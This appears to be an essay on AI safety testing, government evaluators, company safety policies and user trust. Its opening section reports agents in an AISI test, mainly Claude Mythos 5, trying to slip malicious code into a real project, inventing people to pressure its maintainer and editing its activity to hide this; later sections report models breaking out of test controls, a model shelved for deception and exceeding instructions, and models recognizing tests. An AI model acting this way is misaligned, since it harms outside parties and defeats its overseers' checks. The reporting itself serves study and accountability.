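In July 2026, AI agents in an AISI test acted against real people and organizations outside the exercise in ten of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI staff had asked the agents to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. They ran the exercise with seven models. To see the most that the models could do, they left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

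Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The attempt failed because a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admitted that several cases had come close to succeeding. The tenth run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35 attempts.

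AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so it hadn't broken out of a sealed environment. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. This mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had what it needed and still went outside the exercise. Nobody was watching the runs live. A general security alert exposed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and AISI stopped it within about an hour.

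AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Anthropic's first statement emphasized the testing, saying that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October Anthropic was also examining its own model. It published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the same day AISI published a separate investigation.

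For AISI's investigation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

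XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The possible reasons were improved training and greater awareness of the test. Model outputs increasingly include statements that the model may be in a test, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour with customers. The disagreement is useful to outsiders because they can compare the tester's account with the developer's. For most of CAISI's tests of American models, outsiders have at best the developer's account.

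The programmer Willison (2026) began a post about the incident with "It happened again". Five days before AISI's disclosure, Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a third party had misconfigured a test environment in those cases. AISI was therefore not unusually careless, but people may reasonably expect more care from the government body that other testers look to for advice.

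In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, the incident counts against AISI's ability, but its response counts in favour of its integrity. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models, and it wrote that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI disclosed its own mistakes, whereas after the 737 MAX crashes outside investigators had to establish what the FAA had missed. AISI also told the affected parties and promised live monitoring, tighter control of internet access and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, though in August the two were still deciding what the review would cover.

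Developers may care about the incident more than the public does, because they give AISI versions of their models with the safeguards off and need to know that AISI can contain them.

### Washington asks to go first

On 24 September 2026 Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were an unnamed senior American official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

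The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which a month later refused to release the White House's own testing framework. The senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". This stated reason was unrelated to AISI's conduct in July.

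Anthropic seems to have complied. It withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and said that only a set of American organizations had access while it worked with the US government to expand that access. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

There is a reasonable security argument for the request, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet fixed them, and every extra tester is another place from which it could leak. But the request also showed that AISI's access is insecure. Although Britain has spent far more on testing than the United States, an office in Washington could interrupt British testing by speaking to two companies.

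The interruption was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to questions about it, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Two days earlier, President Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents with their models, which also suggested a change of attitude.

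In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) calls the earlier policy a ban, but Politico had described it as a request, which the companies could in principle have refused. He also reports that Britain was preparing to call for international regulation of AI. An international agreement might give AISI a firmer right to see models if the United States signed it.

### A warning published after launch

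The best evidence that the reversal was real came in November, when AISI tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier networks of this kind had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

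| Model | Successful break-ins | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, the network had no security team to notice an intruder, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company.

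AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it within about a week. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December, about two weeks after that launch and nearly three months after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have heard the results earlier, but customers couldn't use them to decide whether to try either model at launch.

The report did check one of OpenAI's own claims. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, a danger level in its own safety rules, and AISI said its results supported that rating for both models. A test like this could expose a company that played down a danger, as Boeing did with MCAS, so the agreement is some evidence of OpenAI's honesty. It would be stronger evidence if the rating only embarrassed OpenAI, but calling a model dangerously good at hacking also tells customers that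 it is very capable.

Most users would care more about whether the public version's safeguards work, which this test couldn't show. OpenAI reports that on its own test set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A government test of these safeguards would be more useful to the public than further proof of what the model can do without them.

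The report also covered only one company. AISI said it expected to test other developers' models in future, but so far only OpenAI has an official result on this network, and it is alarming. A customer could easily conclude that OpenAI's rivals are safer. If developers expect that reaction, they have a reason to give AISI less access or to ask it not to publish its findings.

### China's compulsory approval

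China requires some AI services to undergo a security assessment under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or tools that a company uses only internally. Providers must complete the assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if their service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes any general chatbot.

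The provider first tests its own service or pays an outside assessor to do so. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with materials such as its test questions and the list of words it blocks. Officials then test the model themselves, and the national office reviews the application. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company had failed its first attempt for no clear reason, and that the whole process took months.

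An official technical document from February 2024 sets out what the provider has to test, and a national standard along the same lines took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or damage to the country's image, but it also includes violence and pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights (including privacy), and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The main pass marks were:

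| What the provider checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |

The third test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every awkward question. Some of the questions the model should answer are about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so it has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

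Parts of this list, such as the rule about medical advice, are closer to ordinary users' worries than AISI's weapons and hacking tests. But none of the five groups is devoted to weapons or hacking. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had one of the first chatbots to win approval, in August 2023. Three years later, CAISSI found that the company's GLM-5.2 never refused testers' requests to build attacks when they gave no criminal purpose. The two governments were looking for different things, so both may have tested competently.

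The Chinese process affects releases. Baidu gave invited users access to its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, but didn't open it to the public until 31 August, after receiving approval. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year, and by the end of March 2025 the total was 346. Local offices had also registered 105 applications by the end of 2024, most of which ran on a model that already had approval.

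### What Chinese users can learn from a registration

Since 2024, the CAC has told providers to display the name and registration number of the model they use. It also publishes lists of registered services. Chinese users can therefore find out the government's decision on a chatbot, which American and British users usually can't.

Registration doesn't help users choose between chatbots. Every legal public chatbot has to be registered, and the CAC doesn't publish scores or the names of services it rejected. A registration number shows that a service met the minimum standard, but users can't tell whether it barely passed or did much better than its rivals. Companies seek registration because the law requires it, so the hundreds of registrations aren't evidence that users pressured them.

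People in China report high trust in AI. In the 2025 Trust Barometer, an annual survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72% said they trusted it, compared with 32% in the United States. Chinese attitudes to AI were already favourable before the approval system began. In an Ipsos survey published in January 2022, more than a year and a half before the chatbot rules took effect, 78% of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans.

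General trust in the state and decades of fast growth, in which new technology visibly improved people's lives, could each also explain much of the gap. Some respondents may also be reluctant to criticize a technology that their government promotes. The approval may even put off some users, because people who want a frank answer about Chinese politics have reason to distrust a chatbot that passed a political content test.

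Chinese law keeps unapproved chatbots off the market, so researchers can't separate these explanations by comparing approved chatbots with unapproved ones. They could instead show Chinese users the same chatbot with and without its registration number, as researchers in Europe have done with certification labels. If the number made little difference to users' trust, the high trust probably has another source.

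## How companies choose between safety and commercial advantage

Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, but in the United States and Britain the developer decides when to release a model. Users there depend on what companies do when safety would delay a release or cost the company money. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model they could have sold. Both have written safety policies that let them relax their precautions when a rival doesn't hold back.

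### The models that companies held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI found the problems in its own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This is one of the clearest cases of a company withholding a finished model, and no government tester is known to have been involved.

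OpenAI lost its October launch and some of the money it had spent on the model. But GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only at the start of September, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks after the cancellation, so customers always had a recent model to buy.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a business that lets an AI agent use its accounts doesn't want one that deceives it or exceeds its instructions. A harder test of OpenAI's priorities would be a model that satisfied its customers and endangered only people who weren't its customers. Still, the Wall Street Journal reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it, so OpenAI probably didn't make it for publicity.

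OpenAI had already slowed down that summer, after its models got past the controls meant to contain them during internal hacking tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It also expanded its automatic monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

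Outsiders can't easily check what a company gives up by slowing down. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, but the company was already short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity. A pause in training can free computers for paying customers, so slowing down may have hurt OpenAI's business less than it seems.

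Altman said the shift towards safety would have a downside, but that it was worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected organizations through Project Glasswing instead of selling the model to everyone. The aim was to let those organizations repair their software before attackers had similar tools. AISI's tests support the view that the danger was real, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

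Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model and promised participants up to $100 million in free use. In return, it gained close working relationships with some of the world's largest technology companies and press coverage that described the model as too powerful to sell.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed the Mythos delay among the steps that had cost the company money for the sake of safety. He conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the steps were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he believes that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them hidden from the public, forced Anthropic to act as it did.

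Neither decision is clear evidence that the company put safety ahead of profit, because a company that cared only about profit might have made it too. A delay that also brings some commercial benefit is weaker evidence of good intent, though rivals are more likely to copy it.

### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. GPT-4, released in 2023, had been through six months of tests, and one tester said it took two months to find some of its dangerous abilities. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing. OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

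Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can run through questions in an hour that would take a person weeks to ask, but they cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. Former staff also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical.

Other developers released models before publishing their safety documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. It said the early release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a commitment to openness it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

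xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August. An adviser to the company said it had tested for dangerous abilities before the launch, but for six weeks outsiders couldn't see the results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI publicly, much as appliance makers reported rivals' refrigerators to Energy Star. OpenAI's own record wasn't clean, though. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that the model wasn't at the frontier.

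A late document deprives careful customers of one of the few things they could read before choosing a product, and the delay does the company very little harm. It doesn't prove that the company skipped its tests. The evidence that competition was to blame is stronger for OpenAI, where insiders made the connection, than for Google or xAI.

### Safety policies that allow for rivals

OpenAI's main safety policy is its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and requires safeguards when a model reaches them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

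A reasonable argument for this clause is that OpenAI protects few people by withholding a model if a rival's similar model already helps anyone who wants to build a weapon. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's release is risky enough to trigger the clause. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also leaves the final decision with management. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

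Two commentaries on the revised framework found other gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the framework covered three main kinds of ability (biological and chemical, hacking, and self-improvement) and didn't yet specify what OpenAI would do when a model reached the highest level, "Critical". Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applied only to dangers that someone had already named and could measure.

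Both gaps became important in 2026. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first time it had given any model that rating. It had worked out many of the new safeguards in the previous weeks, while some Astra training and testing was on hold. It then shelved GPT-6.1 for deception, which isn't one of the three main kinds of ability. To its credit, OpenAI did more than its policy clearly required, but users can't count on it to do so again because no policy promises it.

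OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It was still using the existing version when it rated Astra two weeks later.

Anthropic once promised more than OpenAI. In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures, whatever competitors did. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

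Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included this change in a list of complaints about Anthropic in October 2026, and Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that safe development is possible, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. He may be right, but Anthropic can also use this argument to justify almost any decision that keeps it ahead of competitors as good for safety.

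The policy has kept changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps people develop new biological and chemical weapons. New thresholds may be stricter or better defined. But a company that sets its own limits can also loosen one as its models approach it, and outsiders have to compare successive versions closely to notice.

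OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a second document for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act, and says that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires. Calvin complained that Anthropic's equivalent is weaker than its main policy and sets no binding rules for the company's internal use of models. If a company puts only its weaker promises in the legal document, it can drop the stronger ones without answering to a regulator.

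### How far to believe a company's own assurance

Anthropic's risk report argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the part on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that it would very likely have noticed severe and widespread misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably stop most harm anyway. Anthropic admits that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review of the argument written by Claude, the model whose risks it assesses.

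METR, the non-profit that AISI chose to review its July incident, also reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

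That assurance is much weaker than "low risk" suggests. Models' limited abilities offer less protection with every new model, and Anthropic's business is to build more capable ones. If METR is right, a later report could use the same methods and wrongly reach the same reassuring conclusion.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the published report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in the report was accurate.

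Anthropic could have vetoed METR's critical review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing publication, but the review was a light one, based only on the internal version of the report.

In September Amodei called on every frontier developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and committed Anthropic to do so whatever its rivals did. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff closer access to its systems than before, almost matching that of its own risk team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

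METR's greater access did not give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR could still describe what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust.

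One comparison shows why the missing evidence matters. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up in its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the version METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "about 2" would have told readers more.

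Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without outside evaluators, the public would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring assessment.

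METR's criticism can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

Critics still doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would exclude many of METR's staff.

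METR's published reviews suggest that it doesn't simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear, but they don't settle whether Anthropic's power over METR affects its work. The auditors in Gujarat showed that a checker behaves differently when the company it checks can replace it. Other AI developers also have power over their outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

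Even a fully independent auditor would have trouble knowing what to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. They report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. This is a good reason to treat METR's agreement that risk was low as an expert's best guess rather than something like a crash test result.

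### What the companies ask of government

Companies that ask for regulation may want a common rule so that rivals can't profit from their caution. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm that tests alone can lose customers to a faster rival, and a rule that binds both removes that risk. But companies may also want a weak check that gives them credit for safety with little risk of a bad verdict. Their specific proposals can help show which they want. A company that wants a common rule should accept outside enforcement, while one that wants easy credit for safety should prefer tests that can't stop a release.

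OpenAI's requests mostly fit the first reading. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, including common tests, independent assessments and reports of serious incidents. Lehane argued that a technical lead would matter little if people didn't trust AI enough to adopt it. He wanted the rules to cover only the few companies with the most capable models, which weakens the usual suspicion that large firms want regulation to burden small ones.

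OpenAI also backed four California bills, one of which would set independence rules for AI auditors. All four had already passed the legislature, so its support could at most influence whether the governor signed them. Lehane said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and changed its mind because AI's abilities had recently jumped. In 2024 OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter California safety bill, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

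OpenAI's call for more support for CAISI is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release. Government testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and with more funding they would find more. They would also give OpenAI free expert help and a reassuring line for its system cards, without limiting what it could release. On its own, this request would be consistent with OpenAI wanting a weak check. It looks less self-serving alongside the company's request for mandatory assessments, which could embarrass it.

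Anthropic's private lobbying better supports the second reading. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would have needed no licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

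To block a model, the government would have to prove to a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. METR's staff, after reading Anthropic's internal report, could give only a best guess that the risk was low. A government with less access would rarely be able to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, so in practice the company would keep control of its releases.

Mowshowitz described the draft as stronger than the bill it was based on, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it might be no better than passing nothing, because it would displace state laws. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but pointed out that the company had supported California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

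Anthropic's leaked draft is better evidence of what the company wants than a public essay, because Anthropic didn't write it to impress customers. But a lobbyist may ask for less than the company would accept, to get a bill through a divided Congress. The draft may partly reflect both Anthropic's preferences and this tactic. The companies seem willing to accept compulsory tests and disclosure rules that also bind their rivals, but less willing to let anyone else decide whether they can release a product.

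### A shared limit on how capable models become

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that rival developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to keep people in charge while AI development continues. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

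OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. It said it had acted alone in September, pausing training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually report its logarithm, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If these are natural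 logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He pointed out that each company measures loss on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable. A company with more repetitive code would get a lower loss from the same model and reach a shared limit sooner.

His second, more serious objection was that perplexity measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well and can add a great deal of ability. Kaplan gave the example of two of OpenAI's own models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned might be more dangerous.

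OpenAI's proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A company would test itself privately and report its own score, which is less outside checking than TRUSTe gave a website. Kaplan's reply did include outside evaluators working inside the companies.

Each company recommended something it already does. OpenAI says it has tracked perplexity since at least 2019, and Anthropic already had METR's staff in its offices. Each proposal would therefore require less change from the company that made it than from its rivals, though that doesn't make either idea wrong. Combining them, so that outsiders measure every model on the same hidden test once its training is complete, would address more of the objections than either proposal does alone.

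### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. A listing usually puts more pressure on managers not to delay a model, because investors can sell their shares the day a company shelves one, and many employees own shares too.

Anthropic's structure should soften this pressure. Fortune reported in October that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. The seven founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Outside investors therefore can't remove the leadership for delaying a model or for being reckless, so the public has to rely on the founders and trustees. The trust's powers have no end date, but they can be amended.

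Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Mowshowitz reports that the company has contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These gifts reduce what the founders personally gain from a higher share price, but the founders still have an incentive to raise it because the causes that receive the shares would also benefit.

Listing on a stock exchange can make a company's statements more believable, because investors can sue over false or misleading claims in its filings. An exaggerated safety claim that would cost the company nothing in a blog post could lead to an expensive lawsuit if it appeared in a prospectus. The threat of lawsuits may also lead lawyers to replace specific safety promises with general warnings, which would be less useful to customers. And because these lawsuits protect investors from losses, they do little to prevent harm to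 other people that never affects the share price.

Stock-market rules evidently don't guarantee prompt safety reports, since Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card three weeks late even though its parent company, Alphabet, had been listed for years. But if Anthropic held back another model after its shares began trading, outsiders could use the fall in their price as a rough, independent estimate of what the decision had cost.

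## What users did when a company gained or lost their trust

Customers can reward or punish an AI company before it lists on the stock market, because they can switch to a rival in minutes. So far, though, distrust of AI companies hasn't stopped people from using AI more. In June 2026 the analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of the year, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users in May, even as public feeling about AI was getting worse, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). 吳 (2026) reported in the Taiwanese news article *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* that ChatGPT overtook TikTok in the third quarter to become the highest-earning app in the world.

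The simplest explanation is that people find chatbots useful. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's users spend about 215 minutes a month with it. Someone who gets that much help from a product may keep using it even if they think its maker is greedy.

People who distrust the whole industry also have few alternatives. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and China's DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026. Leaving one of them usually means switching to another large AI company's product.

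Users may also feel that a chatbot poses little risk, because a bad answer usually does less damage than a failure in a self-driving vehicle or robotic surgery, and they can ignore it. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) found in American surveys from 2018 and 2020 that people were less likely to support AI when it applied directly to their own lives, but the surveys asked about technologies like these, where a failure could kill the user.

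Some users may believe that someone has already checked the product. Pfeuffer cites research in which people often assumed, without good evidence, that AI products in areas such as healthcare and hiring came with safeguards. An official approval would only confirm what these users already believed.

### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's contract

The best evidence that users sometimes act on trust comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic wanted to keep its Claude models out of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to allow unrestricted use "for all legal purposes", according to *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth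 designated the company a "supply chain risk", which let the Pentagon bar Claude from defence work.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The two companies' stated limits were similar. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's agreement reflected its ban on domestic mass surveillance and required "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Few users could have judged how much the limits differed in practice, but users could easily see that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon and OpenAI had signed.

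### What happened to the two apps

Lee (2026) published daily estimates for the United States in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. The table shows the change from the day before.

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% |
| Claude in-app subscription revenue | +28% | +25% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% |
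| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% |
| ChatGPT removals | – | +295% |

Claude's daily downloads doubled in two days, and the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT almost quadrupled in a single day. On the Saturday, one-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% and Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store.

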